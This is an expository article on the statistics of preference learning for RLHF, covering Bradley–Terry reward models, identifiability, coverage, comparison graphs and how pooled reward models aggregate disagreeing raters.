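# Preference learning from several human raters and mixed prompt distributions: identifiability and coverage

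## Preference data, reward models and the meaning of identifiability and coverage

Preference learning means estimating what people value from their choices between alternatives. Developers of large language models use it once a model can write fluent text. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person finds better, and fit a reward model to these choices, which is a function that gives any response to any prompt a numerical score. Then they train the language model to write responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

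The raters who label preference data often disagree with each other, and the prompts usually come from a mixture of sources. Identifiability concerns what such data would determine if there were an unlimited amount of them. Coverage concerns whether the data include prompts and responses like those for which developers will use the reward estimates. Both matter because a reward model scores every response, including responses the labels provide no information about.

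### From comparisons to a trained policy

Each data point is a comparison consisting of a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a label for the response the rater preferred. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 response pairs. The prompts come from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. Seventeen language models wrote the responses, with two different models answering each prompt. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions labelled the pairs, with three to five raters per pair. Before release, the team kept the three labels that agreed most for each pair and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. This suits anyone who wants one clean label per pair, but it removes much of the disagreement that a study of several raters would need. Other datasets limit such a study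 in different ways. Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM has only one rater per conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and that HelpSteer2 doesn't include rater identities.

To get from labels to scores, nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a reward function r(x, y) lies behind the labels and that

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

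Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. The formula uses only these differences, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The standard use of the model also assumes that every rater has the same reward function r. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) question this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* because raters differ in expertise, attention and values.

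Fitting means choosing the r that makes the recorded labels most probable. With y⁺ for the winner and y⁻ for the loser of each comparison, the fit maximises the log-likelihood

L(r) = Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. The slope of each term is 1 − σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which is the probability that the current r gives to the outcome that did not happen. A comparison on which r already favours the winner by 4 points therefore exerts a pull of only 0.02, while one on which r favours the loser by 4 exerts a pull of 0.98.

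The simplest version uses a linear reward, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the response (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B) and η is a list of weights to estimate. The difference in reward between two responses is then η·[φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)], so estimating η is logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. If a feature has the same value for both responses in every comparison, it cancels, and its weight can't be estimated, however many labels are collected. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) holds φ fixed to make proofs possible, but in practice developers usually retrain the underlying network along with η.

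The last step trains a policy π, which is the language model in its role as a rule that gives each response a probability π(y | x). Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average is over prompts x and responses y generated by π, which the raters never saw, and r̂ is the fitted reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and τ controls how strongly this movement is penalized. Direct preference optimization fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

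### Where the data come from and where the estimates go

Any preference dataset draws on three distributions: prompts from one or more sources, responses from the models that wrote them, and raters from the pool the developer recruited. Each has a counterpart in deployment: the prompts that users will send, the responses that the trained policy will write, and the people whose preferences ought to count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes three corresponding ways in which a reward model has to generalise, to unseen responses, to unseen prompts, and to a broader population of users.

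The prompts and responses determine the comparison distribution, which is how often each prompt and pair of responses appears in the data, regardless of the label. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, a likelihood fit with unlimited data recovers the true win probability for practically every comparison this distribution can produce. The theorem gives no guarantee for comparisons the distribution cannot produce.

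An imaginary platform answers coding and medical questions. Half of its raters are experts (programmers or clinicians) and half are lay people. For many questions, they compare a technical response with a plain one. The set-up follows an example in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), in which medical experts like detailed, jargon-filled responses more than untrained users do. Suppose that on a typical medical question, the technical response scores 2 points higher than the plain one under the experts' reward function and 2 points lower under the lay raters'. Experts then choose the technical response 88% of the time and lay raters 12%.

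Jha looked for a gap between experts and lay people in MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers labelled every comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, the two pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This rate is uncertain because over the full dataset it ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one breaks ties within a pool, and because with only two raters in each pool, some of the reversals will be due to chance.

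### What there is to estimate

Before asking whether data determine "the" preference, one has to say which. There are at least four candidates:

- the win probability, which is the chance that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers y to y′ on prompt x;
- the population-average utility, which is the mean over raters of each rater's own reward for a response;
- the reward function of a group, such as the clinicians;
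- the reward function of one particular rater.

The first two targets, win probability and average utility, can disagree. On the platform's medical question, the technical response starts with a 50% win probability and no lead in average utility. If the experts' lead rises from 2 points to 4 because they care more about the missing detail, the win probability rises only to 55%, since experts were already choosing the technical response nearly every time. The lead in average utility rises to 1, which for a single Bradley–Terry rater would mean a 73% chance of winning. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled win probability as an average of each rater's choice probabilities, so σ flattens large differences in utility before they are averaged. One reward model fitted to everybody's labels follows these pooled probabilities, in effect ranking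 responses by a voting rule called the Borda count.

Liu and colleagues see choosing among these targets, more than finding a richer model, as the central statistical difficulty when raters differ. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want developers to look at groups as well as the average, because a model that suits the average may serve some groups badly. That is a judgement about what the platform is for, and better estimation will not settle it, though statistical analysis can show which of the four targets it is possible to estimate from a given dataset.

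### Identifiability

The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term in 1949. According to Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Koopmans imagined that the researcher knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, as if from an infinite sample, and asked what would still be uncertain. This remaining uncertainty is an identification problem. More data of the same kind cannot resolve it, so the researcher needs stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

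Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, turn this into a definition that covers all four targets. A target is identifiable if it has the same value in any two states of the world that the assumptions allow and that would produce the same distribution of data. In a model with parameters θ, θ is identifiable when different values of θ always produce different distributions. Identifiability is defined separately for each target, so the same dataset can identify one quantity but not another.

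Suppose the platform stores only anonymous labels, one per rater, and half the raters favour the technical response to a medical question. The win probability is identifiable, at 50%, but the rewards of the groups are not. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split of this kind fits two firmly opposed camps, a population in which every rater is equally torn, a population with no preference that the form forced to choose, and any mixture of the three. The platform would want to offer different responses to different users in the first case, average out the noise in the second, and ask users what they need in the third, but the labels give it no basis for choosing among these reactions.

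Having too little data is a different problem from non-identifiability. A hundred anonymous labels are enough to estimate the win probability to within about 10 percentage points, and ten thousand to within 1, but the extra 9,900 labels don't help the platform learn whether its raters form two camps. Conversely, a proof of identifiability guarantees an answer only with unlimited data. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that, for choice data in general, identifiable does not mean precisely estimable at realistic sample sizes.

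### Overlap

Overlap, also called positivity, concerns who labels what. It holds when every kind of rater has a positive chance of labelling every relevant kind of comparison. In the notation of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, with C for the traits of the rater,

0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ | C = c) < 1

for every prompt, every pair of responses and every value c. Nobody can meet this condition literally, because almost all possible texts never appear in any dataset. They therefore fall back on features. If a modest set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward, it is enough for each combination of features to turn up, and the condition becomes one about kinds of comparison.

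On the platform, overlap fails if clinicians label all the medical questions and lay people label all the coding questions. The data then contain no lay judgments of medical responses. If the technical response wins more often on medical questions than on coding questions, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the topic or the raters.

Something similar happened in HelpSteer3-Preference. One company, Scale AI, supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another, Translated, supplied those for prompts in languages other than English. The labels in the first three parts cluster around a clear preference for one response or the other, while those in the multilingual part cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may train its raters to give stronger verdicts, or the multilingual prompts, which came from the older ShareGPT collection,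 may be easier, so that the responses differ less. The coding part slightly favours the first explanation, since its prompts also came from ShareGPT and its labels still cluster around clear preferences. But coding questions in English and everyday questions in Korean differ in many ways even when they come from the same source. Having Scale AI's raters label a few hundred multilingual prompts would have been far more informative than collecting labels for thousands more prompts under the same arrangement.

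### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the data represent the cases that arise in use. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes it as how well the data distribution covers the responses that a policy of interest can produce. The usual measure is a density ratio, the probability of a case in use divided by its probability in the data. For responses, this is π(y | x) / μ(y | x), where π is the policy of interest and μ is the distribution that produced the dataset's responses. The strongest form of the coverage condition requires this ratio to stay below some constant for every prompt and response. Because a comparison involves two responses, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines its coverage coefficient for a pair of policies.

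Suppose medical questions make up 2% of the platform's comparisons but 40% of what users ask after launch. The density ratio for medical questions is then 20, so errors on them count twenty times as much after launch as they do in the dataset. Suppose also that the trained policy adds dosage tables, which no response in the dataset contained. For those responses the ratio is infinite. The rewards for medical questions may well be identifiable in the first case, but the estimates are less precise because there are few comparisons. In the second case, the rewards for responses with dosage tables are not identifiable unless the developer assumes something about r, because the labels give no information about them. If the developer assumes that r is linear, weights learned from other responses might be enough to score a dosage table, but the score would be only as good as that assumption.

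An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues separates the effect of coverage from that of quantity fairly well. They fitted linear reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of these, UltraFeedback, which consists of general instructions. The model fitted to UltraFeedback's own training data picked the labelled winner 82% of the time, compared with 74% and 75% for the models fitted to HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety. However, the datasets also differ in their raters and labelling rules, and the test labels came from another reward model, so the gap may not be entirely due to coverage.

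Thin coverage does the most harm when a policy is trained to maximise the fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues proved that for every sample size above one, there are problems in which a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. A response that raters have hardly ever compared can receive a score that is far too high, which leads the policy to pick it. In the same problems, a method that lowers the scores of rarely compared responses comes close to the best policy as the data grow.

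## Which comparisons determine a reward function

Even if all raters share one reward function r and their labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, unlimited labels cannot fully determine r. What remains undetermined depends on which responses the raters compare with each other.

### A free constant for every prompt

Take any function c that depends only on the prompt, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

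r′(x, y) − r′(x, y′) = r(x, y) + c(x) − r(x, y′) − c(x) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

The functions r and r′ therefore give every comparison the same win probability, so no set of labels can distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and warns against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements.

Suppose the fitted model on the coding and medical platform gives medical responses an average score of 3 and coding responses an average of 1. If we add 5 to every coding score, the model fits the labels equally well. The labels therefore contain no evidence about whether the platform answers medical questions better than coding questions, or about which prompts it handles worst.

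The constants c(x) do not affect policy training. They add E[c(x)] to the training objective, and this term is the same for every policy because the policy does not choose the prompts. The constants also do not affect which of several responses to one prompt scores highest. But developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool that spans many prompts, and there the constants can strongly affect which responses are kept.

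Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much these per-prompt constants affect which responses are selected from a mixed pool. Their main pool had 378 prompts from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, with four responses per prompt, each rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest. For six open reward models, the kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This changed the constants but not the order of responses within each prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

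The largest fall was for a model trained only on comparisons. Its per-prompt constants were evidently informative, although the likelihood does not constrain them. This is probably because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns about good responses within prompts also shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt up or down. This helpful side effect comes from the architecture, and the labels do not guarantee it.

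Ratings can supply the information that comparisons within prompts leave out. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to match each prompt's average rating as well as the differences within prompts. The responses it selected were rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by a model trained on the differences alone. Its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower, at 75.3% against 76.1%, so a developer who relied on the usual benchmarks would have picked the model that was worse for filtering. *WildReward* (2026) reports that a model trained on a global satisfaction scale separates good from bad responses across prompts better than models trained on comparisons. In the HelpSteer test, however, the responses selected by the WildReward model had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models.

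### Comparing answers to different prompts

Raters could also compare answers to different prompts, such as a coding question and a medical question. If the Bradley–Terry model extends to such pairs, the win probability is σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)), and the prompt-specific constants no longer cancel. For 1,000 prompts, 999 such comparisons that connect all the prompts, each with enough labels, would leave one unknown constant for the whole dataset.

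Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, favour comparing responses to different prompts because raters label these pairs more accurately. When one language model writes both responses to the same prompt, the two are often close in quality, and raters make more mistakes on close pairs. In their example, a rater picks the better response with probability σ(β · gap), where β is the rater's ability and the gap is the difference in reward. The rewards of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Raters label about 67% of same-prompt pairs correctly when βs = 1 and 78% when βs = 2. Using different prompts adds the variation in reward between prompts, which widens the average gap and makes more labels correct.

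Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained reward models on 40,000 simulated labels and used each one to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt. Training on comparisons across prompts led to better picks than training within prompts. The advantage was large when the two responses to a prompt were close in quality and shrank when they were far apart.

But the labels came from existing reward models, which already place all prompts on one scale. If their developers trained them only on comparisons within prompts, that scale isn't based on anyone's judgment. A person asked whether a Python function is better than an explanation of a drug interaction might well choose the one whose question matters more. The test also scored only choices within a prompt, so it is evidence that the labels were more informative but gives little evidence about whether the constants were right.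 The results justify trying such comparisons with human raters, but not yet relying on them.

### The comparison graph

The comparisons form a graph in which each node is a response to a particular prompt and each edge joins two responses that raters have compared. Unlimited labels on an edge give the win probability p, and under the Bradley–Terry model the reward gap between the two responses is log(p / (1 − p)). Gaps add up along a path, so the comparisons determine the reward gap between any two connected responses. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states that the rewards are identifiable if the graph is connected and an overall constant is fixed, for example by making the rewards sum to zero. If the graph is disconnected, adding a constant to every reward in one component leaves the win probabilities of all compared pairs unchanged. Comparisons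 within prompts never connect responses to different prompts, so the rewards for each prompt have their own free constant.

A graph can also split within a single prompt. Take four responses to a medical question, of which A and B are technical and C and D are plain. Raters compare A with B and C with D, but never a technical response with a plain one. With unlimited labels, A beats B 73% of the time, a gap of 1, and C beats D 88% of the time, a gap of 2. All three of these reward functions fit perfectly:

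| Reward function | A | B | C | D | Chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain responses do well | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 27% |
| Plain responses do badly | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 88% |
| Both pairs centred on zero | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 38% |

The best response is C in two of the rows and A in the other. A developer who adds a very small penalty on squared rewards, a common way to stabilise a fit, will get the last row. The resulting scores will look ordinary, and nothing in them will show that the relative scores of A and C came from the penalty.

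Adding comparisons between B and C determines all the rewards relative to B. If B and C each win half the time, those rewards are 1 for A, 0 for C and −2 for D. A would then beat D 95% of the time, although nobody has compared them. This prediction depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that reward gaps add up.

With a finite number of labels, a connected graph does not guarantee finite estimates. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that the estimates are finite exactly when, for every division of the responses into two groups, at least one response in each group has beaten a response in the other. Suppose ten raters label each of the three pairs and B beats C all ten times. Neither plain response has then beaten a technical one, so the likelihood keeps rising without reaching a maximum as the scores of C and D fall together. If C wins just once, the estimated gap between B and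 C is log 9, or about 2.2. The true gap is identifiable in both cases, but the ten labels put no upper limit on it in the first.

Language-model datasets usually fall far short of these conditions. Sun and colleagues point out that each response typically appears in only one comparison, giving N/2 comparisons for N responses, so the graph consists of isolated edges. With one label per edge and a separate reward for each response, the best fit makes every winner's reward infinitely higher than its loser's. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, comes much closer to meeting the conditions because its nodes are the models. Sun and colleagues count 1.7 million comparisons among 130 of them.

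A single label gives only the direction of a preference, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank*. Repeated labels on the same pair show how strong the preference is if the logistic formula is right. Kaufmann and colleagues instead use response times, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is strong. In simulations, their method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit while using 61% to 83% as much data.

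### Features instead of separate rewards

Reward models get around the sparse graph by scoring responses through shared features. In the linear model with weights η, each comparison supplies a vector of feature differences, z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). The relevant object is the matrix

Σ = E[z zᵀ],

averaged over the comparison distribution. It is usually called the covariance matrix of the feature differences, and η is identifiable exactly when it has full rank. If Σ lacks full rank, there is a direction v for which E[(v·z)²] = 0. Then v·z = 0 in every comparison that occurs, and η + tv gives the same win probabilities as η for any number t. If Σ has full rank, any two different weight vectors disagree about some comparison in the data.

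Features that describe only the prompt always fail this test, which is how the free constants reappear in the linear model. Combinations of features can fail too. Suppose that in every medical comparison, the technical response has one more unit of jargon and is 200 words longer. With length in hundreds of words, z = (1, 2) every time, and

Σ = [[1, 2], [2, 4]],

which has determinant zero. If the technical response wins 88% of the time, the data establish only that η₁ + 2η₂ = 2. Perhaps raters like jargon and don't care about length, so that η = (2, 0), or perhaps they like length and don't care about jargon, so that η = (0, 1). Now let a trained policy write a short technical response, and compare it with a plain one that is 200 words longer. The chance that the technical response wins is 88% in the first case and 12% in the second.

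A mixture of prompts can help. If technical responses to coding questions have more jargon than plain ones but are the same length, then z = (1, 0) for those comparisons. With half the data from each domain, Σ becomes [[1, 1], [1, 2]], whose determinant is 1, so both weights are identifiable. The coding labels therefore resolve an ambiguity about medical responses, but only if jargon has the same weight in both domains. We can't test this assumption with the labels in this example.

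Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's estimated reward differences approach the true ones as labels accumulate, if the true reward is a smooth function of the features and few comparisons are lopsided. The second condition is in tension with their case for comparing across prompts. Wide reward gaps make labels more reliable but make the size of the gap hard to estimate, since win rates of 98% and 99.5% correspond to gaps of about 4 and 5.3.

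### Connectivity and margin

With thousands of varied texts, the more common problem is a direction that varies, but only slightly. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a connectivity degree λ. Take two candidate reward functions f and g, and compare how much they disagree on the training comparisons with how much they disagree on the responses where the developer will use them:

λ = min over f, g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_test(f − g).

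Here Δf is the gap that f assigns to a pair, and the variance is taken within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. A small λ means that two reward functions can look almost the same on the training data and still differ widely in use.

Both of the earlier conditions are special cases. If each of m responses to a prompt has its own reward and all matter equally in use, λ is m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. This eigenvalue is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. In the example with four responses, λ is 0 for the split graph, about 0.8 for the chain from A to D, and about 2.7 when the same number of labels is spread evenly over all six pairs. For a linear reward, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ after rescaling by the feature variation in the test distribution, and it is zero when Σ lacks full rank.

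The other quantity is the margin, the true reward gap between two responses. A fitted reward orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the gap itself. From this, Pukdee and colleagues derive a lower bound on accuracy that holds with high probability. For any k > 0,

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D · C / (k² λ),

where D is a constant and C falls as the number of labels grows and rises with the flexibility of the model. The bound is useful for its form and much less so for its values. C contains a factor that is about 10 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, but about 22,000 when they lie between −5 and 5.

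One test of the theory used an artificial problem with 16 items and a known reward function. Varying how often the losing responses were good ones moved the connectivity λ from 0.006 to almost 4. Accuracy was reliably poor when λ was low, but a high λ did not ensure good accuracy. Choosing the comparisons to maximise λ helped when margins were large and had no effect when they were small.

They also computed both quantities for their experiment with four public datasets, in which UltraFeedback supplied the test comparisons:

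| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues read this as evidence that accuracy requires both good connectivity and large margins. On their reading, SHP gives higher accuracy than the two safety datasets because its connectivity is better, and UltraFeedback gives higher accuracy than SHP because its margins are larger. Four datasets are too few to separate two causes, and the connectivity figures look odd. By the paper's definition, λ equals 1 when the training and test comparisons have the same distribution, yet λ is only 0.0009 for UltraFeedback against its own test set, and it is higher for SHP. With 10,000 comparisons and thousands of features, the smallest eigenvalue probably reflects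 sampling error as much as coverage.

### When no reward function fits

Real labels may not follow any reward function. Pukdee and colleagues therefore begin with something that exists in any case, the distribution P(x, y⁺, y⁻) of prompts with their winning and losing responses. From it they define the conditional preference distribution,

ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)],

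which is the share of comparisons between y and y′ that y wins. A Bradley–Terry model can represent ω exactly when there is a positive function h for which

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

in every comparison that occurs. The reward is then log h.

The left-hand side is the odds that y beats y′, so the condition requires odds to multiply along a path. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time for the model to hold. This is a strong restriction because the model must reproduce the 45 win probabilities among ten responses with only nine free reward gaps. A dataset with only two responses per prompt has no triangles on which to check the condition, so it cannot contradict the model unless features tie the rewards together.

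Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the model fits whenever the winner and the loser are drawn independently of each other for each prompt, for instance from a strong and a weak text generator. The reward is then log[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)], where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of winners and losers. This reward measures how much more typical a response is of the strong generator, which may not match what people value. When someone creates the winner by editing the loser, the two are dependent, and they treat this as a warning sign that the model may not fit. The model can still fit in that case, because independence is sufficient but not necessary, and they concede that independence is hard to test for long texts.

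Their central result concerns what a fit recovers when the model is wrong. The fit minimises the average negative log-likelihood. Collect its terms for each pair of responses, whichever of the two won, and write Δ for r(x, y) − r(x, y′). The pair then contributes

−ω log σ(Δ) − (1 − ω) log(1 − σ(Δ)),

multiplied by how often the pair appears. This expression is the cross-entropy between the actual win probability and the model's. It equals the entropy of ω, which does not depend on r, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities. Adding up all the pairs gives

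loss(r) = a + b · E[KL(ω ‖ σ(Δ))],

where a and b do not depend on r and the average is over the comparison distribution. The fit therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual win probabilities, with each comparison counting in proportion to its frequency. This closest model is called the KL projection.

To check this, Pukdee and colleagues added cycles to an artificial dataset, so that A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, without changing the projection. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards approached the same target with and without the cycles. The average error in the win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without cycles, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with them, because more data could not remove the part of the error that came from the model.

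Because the projection weights comparisons by frequency, fitting a misspecified reward model to different datasets gives different rewards, even with unlimited labels and no change in any comparison's win probability. Suppose that technical responses beat plain ones 88% of the time on coding questions and 27% of the time on medical questions, and that the reward model has a single weight for technical style. The fitted win probability is then the average of the two rates, weighted by the prompt mix. If 2% of the comparisons are medical, the fitted probability is 87% and the weight is 1.9. The weight falls to 0.6 at 40% medical and to −0.4 at 80%, where the model scores plain responses higher even on coding questions. Adding a large batch of coding comparisons can therefore change the scores of medical responses even if the medical labels stay the same.

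The prompt mix has this effect because the two domains share a weight. If every response to every prompt has a separate reward, each prompt has its own projection, and only the mix of pairs within that prompt affects its fitted rewards. For example, suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the fit gives all three responses the same reward. If raters almost never compare C with A, the fit puts A nearly 2 points above C, although raters usually prefer C to A.

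Giving technical style its own weight in each domain would let the platform's fit recover both win rates whatever the prompt mix, as long as each domain has some comparisons between technical and plain responses. But the developer has to know which weights to separate, and every new weight adds a direction in which the feature differences must vary.

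## What a single reward model estimates when raters disagree

When raters have different reward functions, their pooled labels usually don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, even if each rater's own labels do. A single reward function fitted to the pooled labels is then only the closest approximation to the pooled win probabilities. It often fails to rank responses by population-average utility, and a developer can't detect this failure from anonymous labels.

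### Averaging choices and averaging utilities

Take two responses to one prompt, and let u be a rater's own reward for the first minus that rater's reward for the second. Suppose u = 1 for 70% of raters and u = −4 for the other 30%. The average is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the second response has the higher average utility. But the labels record choices, and the first response wins a share of

0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−4) = 0.7 · 0.731 + 0.3 · 0.018 ≈ 0.517.

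A single reward function reproduces the first response's 51.7% win rate with a reward gap of log(0.517 / 0.483), or about +0.07, so it ranks the first response higher. A single rater with the average utility gap of −0.5 would pick that response only 38% of the time.

The example belongs to a family that *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses to show how large the error can be. At u = −4 the minority already picks the second response 98% of the time. If those raters cared ten times as much, the first response's pooled win rate would fall by only half a percentage point, to 51.2%, and the fit would still favour that response, however much the minority loses.

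An approximation in Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, shows where the gap comes from. With ū for the average of u,

E[σ(u)] ≈ σ(ū) + ½ σ″(ū) · Var(u).

The second derivative σ″ is positive when ū is negative and negative when ū is positive, so disagreement pulls the pooled win rate towards 50%. In the example, the variance is 5.25 and the formula gives 53%, close to the true 51.7%. Disagreement can even move the win rate past 50%, as it does here.

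Disagreement does not always change the ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled fit ranks responses by average utility if the raters' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This condition is implausible in their example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Students from these families would mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students, but the information may decide whether poorer students can afford college. Utilities vary far more for this information than for ordinary advice, and the pooled fit scores it too low.

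### Borda count

A pooled fit does have an exact description when every pair of responses is equally common in the data and each response has its own reward. For each response y, the best fit r̂ then satisfies

average over y′ of P(y beats y′) = average over y′ of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)).

The left side is the average win rate in the data, and the right side is the model's prediction of it. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a version of this equation with an extra term for a penalty on squared rewards. Since the right side rises with r̂(y), a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. The fitted rewards therefore rank responses by Borda count, which is the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues. The name comes from an election rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower.

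Borda count can favour a response that nobody likes much. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of rater judge summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Likes long | Likes short | Slightly prefers medium | Average utility | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

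The medium summary has the lowest average utility and the highest Borda count. In each comparison, two types of rater mildly prefer it and one strongly prefers the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by showing that, when raters choose without noise, a response's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each rater's own ranking. A rater who strongly prefers their favourite response therefore adds no more to its score than one who barely prefers it.

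Disagreement can also come from the instructions that raters receive. In HH-RLHF, raters labelled some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets has no information about which criterion applied to each comparison, so pooling them in effect sets a tradeoff between helpfulness and safety that nobody chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on the combination, then used them to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 4%, and the combined model in 25%. The combined model's accuracy on helpfulness was 68%, compared with 73% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels.

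### Raters with firm preferences count for less

For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues describe the same bias in terms of how much each rater counts. Let rater i have weights ηᵢ, so that this rater picks the first response with probability σ(z·ηᵢ), where z is the vector of feature differences. The pooled estimate η̂ satisfies

E[σ(z·η̂) z] = E[σ(z·ηᵢ) z],

where the right-hand average runs over raters as well as comparisons. If z has a normal distribution with mean zero, integration by parts turns each side into the covariance matrix of z times a weighted vector. The matrix cancels, leaving

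η̂ ∝ E[wᵢ ηᵢ], with wᵢ = E[σ(z·ηᵢ)(1 − σ(z·ηᵢ))].

The factor wᵢ is the average variance of rater i's choices, so it is largest for raters who pick almost at random and small for raters who would nearly always make the same choice on a given pair.

Suppose there is a single feature, z is standard normal, and the weight is 1 for 70% of raters and −4 for the rest. Then w is about 0.21 for the first group and 0.09 for the second. The majority contributes 0.7 · 0.207 · 1 = 0.145 and the minority contributes 0.3 · 0.091 · 4 = 0.109 in the opposite direction, so the estimate has the majority's sign, although the average weight is −0.5. As a rater's preferences become stronger, w shrinks roughly in inverse proportion, so the rater's total influence levels off, and doubling the strength of already strong preferences adds almost nothing to it. Aouad and colleagues state that this influence vanishes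 in the limit, but that does not follow from their formula.

### Near-duplicate responses

Average utility depends only on the raters, whereas Borda count also depends on which alternatives each response was compared with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common types of rater. One type assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, 5 against 4.5 and 4, and raters choose it over the first 50.2% of the time. But they choose the first over the third 57% of the time, and the second over the third only 52% of the time. Suppose the first two responses are equally common in the data. The pooled fit then ranks the second response highest when the third makes up 2% of responses, but ranks the first highest when the third makes up 4%.

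Someone could cause this switch by adding one near-copy of the third response, with a word or two changed, and sampling it as often as the original. The copy adds no information about what raters value, yet its effect would remain even with unlimited labels. Disagreement between raters thus creates the same dependence on the mix of pairs as cyclic preferences do.

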